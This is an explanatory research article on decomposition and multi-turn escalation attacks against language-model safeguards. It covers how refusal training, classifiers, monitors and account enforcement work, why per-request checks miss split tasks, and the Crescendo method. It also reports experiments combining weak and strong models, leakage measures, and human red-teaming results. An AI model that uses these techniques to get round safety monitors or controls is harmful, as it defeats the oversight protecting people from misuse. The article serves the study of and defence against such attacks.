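# Task decomposition and multi-turn escalation attacks on language model safeguards

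## What safeguards check, and two ways to spread a harmful request

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to these models through chat apps and programming interfaces. A model that can explain chemistry to students can also explain it to someone who wants to poison people, so the companies use safeguards against harmful help. These include training that teaches the model to decline some requests, filters that block text, monitors that read requests and answers, and rules for cutting off customers' access. Most safeguards judge one request at a time, with or without its answer. Since 2023, researchers have studied two ways to get past these checks by spreading the harmful part across several requests. A decomposition attack splits a harmful goal into subtasks that are each acceptable alone,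 then combines the answers. Multi-turn escalation moves one conversation in small steps towards content that the model would refuse if asked for it directly.

### From a request to an account

A request is one message that a user, or a program acting for the user, sends to a model. A turn is that message and the model's reply. A conversation is a series of turns in which each reply can draw on everything before it. A session is a period of use that may include several conversations or one long automated task. An account is a customer's registration with a company, through which the company bills them and can ban them.

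The model keeps nothing between requests. When a user sends a tenth message, the app sends the previous nine along with it, replies included, and the model processes the whole transcript afresh. Agents, which are models that run in a loop and use tools such as a browser or a code editor, work the same way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes how an agent at each step reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the tool's output is added to the transcript for the next step. So the model usually has all the context within one conversation, but it has nothing from the user's other conversations unless the company's software adds something from them to the transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its flagship model, describes one such addition, called safety context,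 which brings together warning signs across conversations.

An account does not always correspond to one person. A company that builds a homework helper on an API may send questions from ten thousand pupils through a single account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a guidance page for such companies, suggests storing an ID with every call and assigning IDs to individual users. OpenAI offers its business customers an optional field for user IDs, so that it can act against one user without cutting off the whole app. One person can also open several accounts. Account linkage means knowing that requests from different sessions or accounts come from the same party.

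### The layers, from the model outwards

The innermost layer is trained refusal. Developers train the model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests or giving only the safe part of an answer. Because the model processes the whole conversation, trained refusal can take earlier messages into account. Attackers can defeat it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get help that the training should have ruled out. Developers test refusal by running known jailbreaks against the model without its other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement from two days before Astra's release, reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap arises because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, though half of them came from an attacking program that had supplied none of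 Astra's training data. Such a test includes only requests that the model should refuse, so it gives no information about requests that the model should answer and that do damage only together.

The same model can behave more safely in one product than in another. Chat apps put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's app improved how the model handled harmful requests, compared with the programming interface without a system prompt, in both single exchanges and conversations of several turns.

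Classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, run alongside the model. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each looking for one kind of harm. When one flags text, Anthropic's software can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. These classifiers must process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at that volume, checking a single message or answer is attractive because it takes little computation.

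Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers examined outputs in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on their successors, describes this as a source of vulnerabilities and introduces exchange classifiers, which evaluate each response in its full conversational context. Because this takes more computation, the new system first uses a lightweight probe to check all traffic for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

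A monitor is a second system that reads a model's traffic and flags or blocks misuse. The line between monitors and filters is blurry, and Pramod and colleagues count input and output filters as the simplest monitors. OpenAI uses a two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier checks only whether a passage touches on one of those subjects. If it does, a language model that OpenAI trained for the task compares the answer with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it belongs in a high-risk category. The system scans the messages of a conversation, but each verdict applies to a particular response.

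Some monitors review interactions after they happen. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about a whole account. The company says this helps it find behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. For the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, human reviewers check the users flagged through the summaries and confirm a violation before Anthropic acts.

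Account enforcement is the outermost layer. At OpenAI, an account that reaches certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. The company can then add monitoring, tighten what it blocks, restrict the most sensitive capabilities, or ban the account. Enforcement can also affect the innermost layer, because Astra applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". It also tends to come late, because a pattern has to build up first, and by then the user already has the answers.

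Per-request, or stateless, screening decides whether to allow or block a request from that request alone. Examples are input filters, and output filters that examine an answer by itself. A context-aware, or stateful, defence also uses earlier requests, answers, sessions or accounts. Some monitors fall between the two, reading a whole conversation but nothing from previous ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that standard monitors do treat conversations in isolation. Technical limits can also prevent a monitor from linking requests. OpenAI acknowledges that some requests through its programming interface arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so the system that watches its agents for unauthorised actions cannot join those requests into one record.

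### Where the forbidden answer appears

As a harmless example of the two methods, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a new detective novel and instructs it never to reveal the murderer. One reader escalates by asking about the setting, then the characters, then who had a motive. After a dozen messages, the chatbot names the murderer, which it would have declined to do at the outset. Another reader decomposes the question by asking, in separate conversations, where each guest was that night, when the last train left, and who owned a key to the library. The chatbot is allowed to discuss these facts, which all appear in the opening chapters. He works out the murderer's name from the answers, though the chatbot never gave it.

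An escalation attack ends in a forbidden answer, so a filter on answers has at least one chance to catch it, however innocent the earlier messages were. In a decomposition attack, no single answer needs to be forbidden, because the harm lies in the combination, and the user can combine the answers outside the system, where the provider has no filter. A filter that judged every individual message and answer correctly would therefore stop an escalation attack at its last step but allow every request in a decomposition attack.

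Pramod and colleagues define decomposition as splitting a harmful task into sub-requests that together accomplish the harmful intent, though none does so individually. In Brown and colleagues' version, the attacker also has a weaker model without safeguards, which is too limited to complete the task but can assemble a final answer from the pieces that the stronger model supplies. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, all the pieces reach one agent in one conversation, whereas Brown and colleagues have in mind many independent queries. Both count as decomposition, but a defence that reads whole conversations could in principle spot the first arrangement and would need account linkage for the second. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

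The term "multi-turn" is used even more loosely. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attack testing, applies it to two kinds of attack. In an iterative attack, the attacker keeps rewording one request until a version works, and the earlier conversation matters little. Other attacks exploit the conversation itself. For example, Crescendo, an automated method from 2024, builds on the model's answers to earlier benign questions. Only this second kind counts as escalation.

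The line between escalation and decomposition is not always clear either. A reader who stops one question short of the murderer's name and guesses it has done both. What counts as forbidden also depends on the company's policy. The question about the last train is a dual-use request, meaning that ordinary users make it for good reasons but it could also serve a forbidden goal. A publisher could have its chatbot refuse all questions about trains, which would hamper the second reader but annoy other readers.

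Real safeguards face the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%.

### Counting attacks and false alarms

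Suppose researchers test a chat service on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations (the numbers here are invented). With the monitor off, 60 of the attacks get harmful help from the service, so the attack success rate, the share of harmful test tasks that an attack completes, is 60%.

That figure says nothing yet about what the service contributed. If a weaker model without safeguards completes 20 of the same tasks by itself, then access to the guarded model is worth 40 further tasks to the attacker. This difference is the misuse uplift, which Brown and colleagues write as

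Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where T is the set of tasks, r_attack is the share completed by attacking the guarded model and r_weak the share that the weak model completes when the attacker simply asks it. An attack with a high success rate on easy tasks may have an uplift near zero.

An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI reports a defender success rate for attackers who adapt over several turns, and it counts the model as successful against n attempts only if all n fail. This standard is hard to meet because even if each attempt had only a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker with 20 attempts would get through about 64% of the time.

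The researchers then turn on the monitor, which flags 80 of the 100 attacks and 50 of the 1,000 harmless conversations. Its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 80%, and its false-positive rate is 5%. Recall alone doesn't determine the attack success rate, which also depends on which attacks the monitor flags. Suppose the 80 flagged attacks include 45 of the 60 that would have succeeded and 35 of the 40 that would have failed anyway. If every flag leads to a block in time, 15 attacks still succeed, and the attack success rate drops from 60% to 15%. A monitor that flagged only the 40 attacks that would have failed anyway would have a recall of 40% but leave the success rate at 60%.

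Most monitors produce a score, and the company flags scores above a threshold it picks. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation. The test has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 possible pairs of one attack and one harmless conversation. If the attack scores higher in 90,000 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

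A monitor can have a good AUC and still be impractical, because a company can stop or review only a small fraction of harmless traffic. That is why Pramod and colleagues also report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. Even 10% is high for a service with millions of users. In the invented test, 80 of the monitor's 130 flags were real attacks, but only because the researchers had included one attack for every ten harmless conversations. With the same 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate, on a million conversations containing 100 attacks, the monitor would raise about 50,000 flags, and fewer than one in 600 would be an attack.

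## Splitting a task so that no single part is harmful

Suppose a company lets its employees look up average salaries but not any one person's pay. An employee asks for the average salary of the ten people in an office, and the database returns 50,000. She then asks for the average of nine of them, leaving out one colleague, and gets 49,000. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 441,000, so the colleague earns 59,000. Neither answer contains that figure, which the company's rules forbade her to ask for.

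### Lessons from statistical databases

Database designers call this the inference problem, and were working on it decades before language models existed. An early rule was to refuse statistics about very small groups, but that doesn't help here because groups of nine and ten people aren't very small. Designers also tried refusing statistics about groups that include nearly everyone, since subtracting such a group's figures from the total reveals the figures for the few people left out.

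*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that a questioner can get round limits on both the minimum and maximum group size. In its invented database of twelve people at a college, users may ask only about groups of two to ten. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so no one may ask about her directly. But the five women earn 90,000 in total and the four other than Dodd earn 75,000, so Dodd earns 15,000. The paper concluded that severe limits on group size would make the database useless for statistics and still fail to protect the records.

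In a later survey of defences, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer (1983) distinguished memoryless controls, which keep no record of earlier questions, from audit-based controls, which do. The first kind amounts to per-request screening, and the second is a context-aware defence. Auditing had its own drawbacks. One version refuses a question if its group shares more than a few people with the group in an earlier question. That would have protected the colleague's salary, but it would also stop someone from getting the total pay of all staff and then that of the men, and Denning and Schlorer dismissed it as having no practical interest. A subtler version, the audit expert, keeps a table of everything a user could calculate from the totals given so far and detects when a new answer would isolate one person. It catches only exact disclosures, so a user might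 still learn that a salary is close to 59,000. Other designers added random error to the answers, which makes the result of a subtraction less accurate but does the same to the statistics that honest users want.

The owner of a salary database can list the secrets and calculate what any set of answers reveals about them, whereas a chatbot provider, like anyone else, cannot list everything that follows from a set of paragraphs about chemistry.

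### From databases to language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made the corresponding argument about language models. They describe a filter as a function that lets a text through if it belongs to a set P of permissible texts and otherwise replaces it with something permissible, such as an apology. A perfect filter of this kind guarantees that every text the user receives is in P, but it guarantees nothing about several texts taken together. Write the harmful text as

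w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}),

where each piece eᵢ is in P and S is the structure, meaning the way the pieces fit together. The user asks for each piece in a separate conversation and supplies S himself. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. It makes no difference whether the filter judges the meaning of a text or looks for forbidden words.

In the extreme case, any forbidden text can be split into permitted pieces, because all text consists of letters and a model that could not write letters would be useless. Glukhov and colleagues go further and argue that if a filter lets through even two different answers, a user could in principle recover any text from a sufficiently obedient model, much as a player of twenty questions works out a name from yes-or-no answers. They thought that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, would have struggled to answer in the way this requires. They also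 credit Isaac Asimov with an early version of the idea. In his fiction, several robots poison a human by each performing an act that seems innocent to them.

Glukhov and colleagues considered a filter that would stop these attacks. A provider could allow only questions and answers from a list approved in advance and check every combination. But the model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and checking the combinations could take unreasonable resources. They recommended that providers treat the problem as one of computer security, controlling access and monitoring users. The paper shows that such attacks are possible, but it has no experiments with mosaic prompts and so does not show how often they work.

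### The formal condition

Pramod and colleagues state the condition for a decomposition attack in symbols. Let h be the harmful goal and q₁, …, qₖ the requests. Then

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i,

where ⊨ means "accomplishes" and ⊭ means "does not accomplish". The salary example has k = 2. In the harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues use, k runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

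This condition is fairly weak, because a request can fall short of the whole goal and still be objectionable. If someone splits a burglary into "plan the route" and "help me pick this particular neighbour's lock tonight", the split meets the condition, but a filter could refuse the lock request on its own merits. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, therefore set a stricter test for the tasks in their study. The service must refuse the goal when someone asks for it directly. The attacker's own model must be unable to complete the task without the service. That model must also be able to split the task into two or more requests, none of which is sufficient alone and each of which a per-request classifier ought to allow. The test excludes attackers who need no help and splits that a good filter could stop.

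Some goals cannot be split this way. A question about a single fact, such as the year a bridge opened, has no parts to ask about separately.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

Counting forbidden answers will miss an attack in which no single answer is forbidden. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring what the attacker learns. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, so each attempt scores one or zero. Most jailbreaks are attacks of this kind, as is multi-turn escalation. An inferential adversary wants to know something, whether or not the model ever states it, so the score measures how much surer the attacker becomes.

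Their measure, impermissible information leakage (IIL), compares the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after the attack:

IIL = p(a\*|h,q) · log [ p(a\*|h,q) / p(a\*|q) ].

Here q is the harmful question, a\* is its correct answer, and h now stands for the notes the attacker has collected from the model. In the detective novel example, a reader gives the gardener a 10% chance of being the murderer, asks the chatbot a few permitted questions, and ends up 90% sure. The ratio is 9, its natural logarithm is about 2.2, and the leakage is 0.9 × 2.2, or about 2. A reader who went from 0.1% to 0.9% would also score 2.2 on the logarithm alone, though he would still have almost no idea who did it. Multiplying by the final belief reduces his score to about 0.02. Like misuse uplift, the measure excludes what the attacker already knew.

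Glukhov and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and kept 744 that at least one safety filter would have blocked. The attackers were small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the targets were models of about 70 billion parameters with filters on their inputs and outputs. The attacker could ask the target at most six questions. The researchers compared decomposition with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model complies.

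Decomposition yielded more information on average than the jailbreak, and the filters flagged it less often. On one biology question, the small model initially assigned 84% probability to a wrong option and 10% to the right one. Decomposition raised the probability of the right option to 98.5%, and the jailbreak raised it to 80%.

The researchers also attacked a target that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning lowered the target's own score on the weapons test from 66% to 37.5% (random guessing would score 25%) and its score on a general knowledge test by about six points. Decomposition still worked about as well as it had before unlearning. The team lacked the resources to tune the unlearning carefully, so a better version might have resisted the attack.

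Decomposition also failed often. The small models tended to write subquestions that left out necessary context, a particular problem for cyber questions about a given piece of code. Some chemistry questions asked for a single fact, and for these the "subquestion" was sometimes just the original question.

The test format also favours the attacker, because picking the correct answer from four options is much easier than working it out from nothing. The questions are proxies for dangerous knowledge, since the experts behind the test didn't consider the individual questions and answers dangerous. The results support the claim that permitted answers carry information about a forbidden one, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone could use that information to do harm.

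### A guarantee and its price

Because leakage is a number, a provider could in principle promise to keep it below a limit. Glukhov and colleagues call this information censorship. A defence meets it if the expected leakage is at most ε for every attacker in an assumed class and every set of k questions. They derived it from work on privacy, where researchers had already found that removing names from a dataset doesn't protect people if someone can combine it with other datasets.

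The mechanism that they propose comes from a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which chance partly decides what the respondent says. With probability t, the provider returns the model's real answer, and otherwise it returns something safe and uninformative, such as an empty reply. Safe replies leak nothing, so the expected leakage from a question is at most t times what the real answer would leak. To keep it below ε, the provider sets

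t = ε / (the most that any single question could leak),

or t = 1 if that fraction is greater than one. Suppose the worst question leaks 2 units, as in the detective novel, and the provider wants at most 0.1 per question. Then t is 0.05, and the user gets a real answer one time in twenty.

Honest users lose just as much. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a safe reply is useless to these users, the expected usefulness of the service falls to exactly t times its original value, or 5% of it in this example. The provider could apply the mechanism only to a few sensitive topics, but a toxicologist asking about them would get the same uninformative replies as a poisoner.

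Even so, the protection weakens as an attacker asks more questions. In the simplest case, where the answers don't reinforce one another, leakage over k questions can reach kε. At 0.1 units per question, the limit after twenty questions is 2 units, which is all the information there was to leak. The bound is looser when answers do reinforce one another. The provider therefore has to know how many questions one attacker has asked, and an attacker with several accounts can hide that.

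A more general result in the same paper applies to any defence that meets the limit, not only to random refusals. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only to the extent that what she wants to know differs from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answer makes the attacker more confident of something harmless. This states the dual-use problem mathematically, and it is hard to see a way around it for subjects such as toxicology. The bound is less practical. To calculate ε, a provider would need a list of harmful questions, a model of what attackers already believe, and the worst possible set of k questions. According to the paper, that set is very hard to find because there are so many combinations. The experiments covered filters, refusal training and unlearning, but not random refusals.

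### Two models that are safe separately

In the attacks described so far, the guarded model supplies all the pieces. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, considered attackers who have more than one model. They argued that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A strong model with good safeguards will do the hard part, and a weak open model, whose refusal training is slight or easy to remove, will do the harmful part. Attackers can therefore split a wider range of tasks, because not every piece has to get past the guarded model's safeguards.

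In the formal threat model, the attacker has a set of language models. In each round he looks at everything he has received so far, chooses a model and a prompt, and gets an output. He wins if some output has the harmful property he wants, and loses if none does within a fixed number of rounds. If the set contains only one model, this is the ordinary misuse test that developers already run.

Jones and colleagues ran their largest test on programs with deliberately planted security flaws. They had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, write 100 programming tasks and three possible flaws for each, which made 300 cases. An attempt counted as a success if the program both did its job and contained the flaw. Here is how often five weak models succeeded alone, when simply asked, and in combination with Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded by itself:

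| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Misuse uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

On their own, the Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the weak models nearly always answered but often wrote code that didn't work. To test whether combining models mattered, and not just splitting the task, the researchers also had each model do all the subtasks by itself. Llama 2 70B then reached 3.3% and Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero.

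They found the same pattern in other tasks. To write scripts that attack other computers, a weak model chose which questions to ask the strong one, so no person had to plan each split. Mixtral succeeded in 11% of these cases alone and 22% with Claude 3 Opus. With text-to-image models, the better single model succeeded at making explicit pictures in unrealistic settings 2% of the time, and the pair succeeded 30% of the time. For political messages aimed at simulated social media users, combining models gave an advantage of 5 percentage points when a message had to work on one user and 33 when it had to work on two at once.

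These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers acknowledge weaknesses in them. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, because having experts check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. A language model wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 played the social media users, imitating people based on old tweets. The judge's errors probably can't explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but smaller differences, such as Mixtral's six points, might disappear under a stricter assessment. The team made only modest attempts to jailbreak the strong models and suspected that a better jailbreak would have worked on some of the tasks, but their argument would still apply to a model that nobody could jailbreak.

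Testing models separately can miss the harm they make possible together. One developer may release a strong model because it refuses harmful requests, while another releases a weak model because it can't do anything dangerous. Both test results are correct, but neither developer has tested the two models together. Each new release can also be combined with existing models, so a model that was safe to release in March may no longer be safe in June, even though nobody has changed it. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with the other available models for as long as it is in use.

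Taken to its limit, the argument would count against almost any useful tool. Jones and colleagues note that a model that could only explain things clearly might still help an attacker by preparing material for a weaker model. A good textbook can do that too. They conclude that developers should weigh the benefits of a capability against what it adds to everything else an attacker can get, not that developers should withhold such models.

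### Who can do the splitting

One objection to this kind of attack is that anyone who can divide a harmful task into the right pieces and combine the answers must already know most of what he needs. In the extreme case, a user could extract any forbidden text letter by letter, but to know which letters to request he would already need the text. Glukhov and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that a mosaic prompt requires the user to know both the structure and the right questions, and that this may be a strong assumption. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about their own attacker. If he can produce the harmful output himself, he can "misuse" any model by having it copy the output, and we learn nothing about the model from this. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown and colleagues, 2025) excludes this case from its test by assuming that the attacker doesn't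 know the answer.

The attack matters only for people who can identify the parts of a task but can't do all of them. Many people are in this position, such as a building contractor who can list the trades a house needs but can't do the wiring or plumbing. For some tasks, though, the hard part is knowing what to ask or making the pieces work together, and someone who can split such a task gains little from the attack.

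The attacker may not have to supply the structure himself, either. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that he might learn it from the model. In their 2025 experiments and in some of Jones and colleagues' tests, a small model did the splitting, sometimes badly. Attacks on databases changed in a similar way. An early attack, the individual tracker, worked only if the questioner already knew enough about a person to single them out. Denning and colleagues then found a general tracker, a single formula that reveals any blocked statistic in a database and requires no prior knowledge of anyone in it. They showed that almost all databases have one and that it is usually easy to find. The comparison is imperfect, because subtraction always combines two totals correctly, while a person combining technical instructions can misunderstand them or miss an error.

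A more capable weak model is better at splitting tasks and using the answers, so the attacker gains more from access to a strong model. But it can also do more alone, which reduces the gain. The table shows signs of both effects. Llama 2 13B was too weak to make much use of Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B gained the most, and Mixtral, which had the highest success rate alone, gained only six points. Five models are too few to establish a trend, though, and Mistral 7B gained four times as much as Mixtral despite doing almost as well alone.

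Even an expert can gain something from the models. Jones and colleagues point out that a capable person who wants to automate the work is limited, because he has to fix one strategy in advance and can't attend to each case. Someone who could write a single manipulative message by hand can't write a different one for each of ten thousand people. The models let him work at that volume, and a test of only whether he could have done the task himself would miss this gain.

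## Escalating step by step within one conversation

An attacker who splits a task has to choose the pieces and combine the answers. Multi-turn escalation requires neither step, because the model writes the whole forbidden text at the end of one conversation. The best-known method of this kind is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), published at USENIX Security in 2025.

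### The Crescendo pattern

A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question near the attacker's goal that ordinary users also ask. Each later request goes a little further and builds on the model's previous reply, so most of the specifics come from the model. By the final step, the conversation already contains much material close to the forbidden content, and the last request looks small.

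An input filter has little to catch, since the attacker's own messages need not contain anything forbidden. An output filter has a better chance. Russinovich and colleagues first tried the method by hand on seven chat systems and models, using ten tasks that the models' training should have ruled out and at most four attempts at each. It failed on only one task with one model, Google's Gemini Ultra. On two of the tasks, Google's output filter caught Gemini Pro's final answer, and the researchers had to run the model without the filter to confirm that it had complied.

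They then built a tool that used GPT-4 as the attacker and ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. With GPT-4 as the target, at least one of the ten runs succeeded for 49 of the 50 requests, which gives the 98% usually quoted. On average, a single run succeeded 56.2% of the time. For Gemini Pro, the two figures were 100% and 82.6%. The higher figures apply to an attacker willing to start over nine times, and the lower ones to a single conversation.

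Repeated attempts helped other methods too. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills one very long prompt with examples of a model complying, succeeded in 37% of its runs against GPT-4 but worked at least once on 86% of the requests. According to the paper's summary, Crescendo outperformed its rivals on GPT-4 by 29–61%. Those percentages are the gaps in average success rate, 16 to 34 percentage points, divided by Crescendo's own rate.

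GPT-4 also judged the answers. Sometimes it wrongly did not count an answer as a success because the content broke safety rules, even though it agreed that the answer did what the task asked. The researchers added a second GPT-4 check to reverse these verdicts and read the highest-scoring answers themselves.

### What the earlier steps contribute

To find out why the method works, Russinovich and colleagues analyzed a short conversation with a mild target, getting Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They first brought up swearing in general, then the specific word, and finally asked the model to use it. Because the model's weights were public, they could see the probability of each possible next word. They counted a reply as compliance if it began with "Sure" and as refusal if it began with "I", as in "I cannot".

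| Conversation | Probability that the model complies with its last request |
|---|---|
| Middle step alone | 36.2% |
| Opening, then middle step | 99.99% |
| Middle step, then last step | 17.3% |
| Opening, middle step, last step | 99.9% |
| Opening, middle step, last step naming the word outright | under 1% |

The opening request was not objectionable, but without it the model would probably have refused the middle step, and the last step would have failed about five times in six.

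In the bottom row, the same two preparatory steps came first, but the attack failed when the final request named the word instead of referring back to it. So the earlier conversation had not simply switched off the refusal training. Plausibly, the training had taught the model to react to explicit wording in the latest message, and a request that referred back to the model's own reply didn't contain that wording.

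In a further test, the researchers fed the model its own reply to the middle step one sentence at a time and measured how likely it was to comply with the last step after each addition. The probability climbed as the reply grew longer, but faltered where the reply mentioned that the word was controversial. When they deleted the most influential sentence, the probability still climbed to 100%, and deleting other influential sentences gave similar results. The effect therefore came from the accumulated text rather than any single sentence.

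These results cover only one model, one request and one swear word, and the first word of a reply is only a rough sign of what follows. Gradual escalation may also overcome a refusal to swear more easily than a refusal to help with a weapon.

### Three explanations

Russinovich and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the model imitates the recent context. A language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, so it is more likely to produce material on a subject when the conversation already contains a lot of it. They illustrated this by adding more and more angry context to a harmless sentence between two friends. Each addition raised the probability that Llama 2 would continue with an insult. They suspected that a model gives special weight to text it wrote itself.

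The other explanation is a comparison with the "foot-in-the-door" technique from psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one. A common account is that agreeing once changes how people see themselves. If something similar happened in a language model, it should matter whether the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested this while looking for a third explanation in the internal activations of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first trained a classifier to tell the activations for harmful answers from those for harmless ones, using 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on exchanges it had not seen.

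They then applied the classifier to the final, harmful answer in each of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the answer's wording fixed and varying only how much of the preceding conversation was included. The classifier rated the answer as more harmful when only the last request preceded it. Adding one earlier turn usually lowered the rating sharply, and with the whole conversation included, the activations lay closer to the harmless examples. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the classifier marked a considerably larger share of the answer as harmful.

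On this account, each request keeps the network in a state typical of harmless exchanges, so the model never starts to refuse. By the last request, the model has all the context it needs for the forbidden answer and still processes the request as an ordinary one.

To test whether authorship mattered, the researchers pasted the entire conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message, so that nothing marked the replies as the model's own. The classifier's verdicts barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. This is evidence against a literal foot-in-the-door effect and against the idea that a model gives more weight to its own words than to a user's. When the researchers instead stopped the final answer from drawing on the earlier replies, it looked more harmful in some conversations and about the same in others. Where it looked about the same, the user's messages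 were probably mainly responsible for the attack's success.

The idea that the model imitates its context holds up better under these tests than the psychological comparison does. It also fits the findings about activations, which show where in the network the context has its effect more than they explain why.

The activation findings themselves call for caution. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that the classifier may have picked up something other than harmfulness that differs between single exchanges and conversations. Their four comparisons didn't include a long chat on an unrelated subject followed by the same harmful answer, which would have shown whether any conversation shifts the activations. They also looked closely at only five conversations, all with an 8-billion-parameter model.

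### Why a defence trained on single prompts carried over badly

The same study included a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence from 2024 that changes how a model processes harmful text. For each harmful training example, let r be the activations of the original model and r′ those of the model in training. The training minimises

max(0, cos(r, r′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The model thereby learns to process harmful text in a way that bears no relation to how it did so before, and its output tends to turn into a refusal or gibberish. A second part of the training keeps the activations for harmless text as they were.

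In their developers' tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks not covered in training to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful tasks, and 54.2% succeeded against a model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary model. The effect varied by task, with the success rate falling from 55.6% to 7.1% on one and rising on another.

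The 3.8% and 54.2% figures come from different tests with different judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its cause is clearer. The harmful examples in the training were single exchanges, and the defence acts when the model's activations resemble those. At the end of a Crescendo conversation, the activations resemble the harmless examples, which the model was trained to leave alone. Developers can train on whole conversations, but those conversations have to cover the routes that attackers take.

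### People as attackers

Crescendo's developers automated their attack, but people had been running multi-turn attacks by hand for some time. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how well professionals do this in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They tested four defences, including circuit breakers, each built on Llama 3 8B, with 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The attackers were experienced red teamers, whom companies pay to find ways past a model's safeguards. Each had 30 minutes per task in an ordinary chat window and no access to the model's internals. Up to three people tried each task independently. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked every claimed success.

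The team also ran six automated attacks, two of which had access to the model's weights, and counted a task as broken if any of the six worked. On the three defences where they could make this comparison, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for the six. In its developers' own tests, every published automated attack on the fourth defence, a commercial system called Cygnet, had a 0% success rate. The red teamers broke it on 70.4% of tasks. A successful attack took 12 to 18 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

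Automated scores were also a poor guide to which defence would hold up better against people. Cygnet did better than circuit breakers against automated attacks, but human attackers found Cygnet easier to break.

In a separate test, the red teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had removed from a model by unlearning. Over 240 hours, they beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points on a set of 43 questions. They succeeded less often than on HarmBench, and Li and colleagues suspect that the red teamers' lack of biological training held them back.

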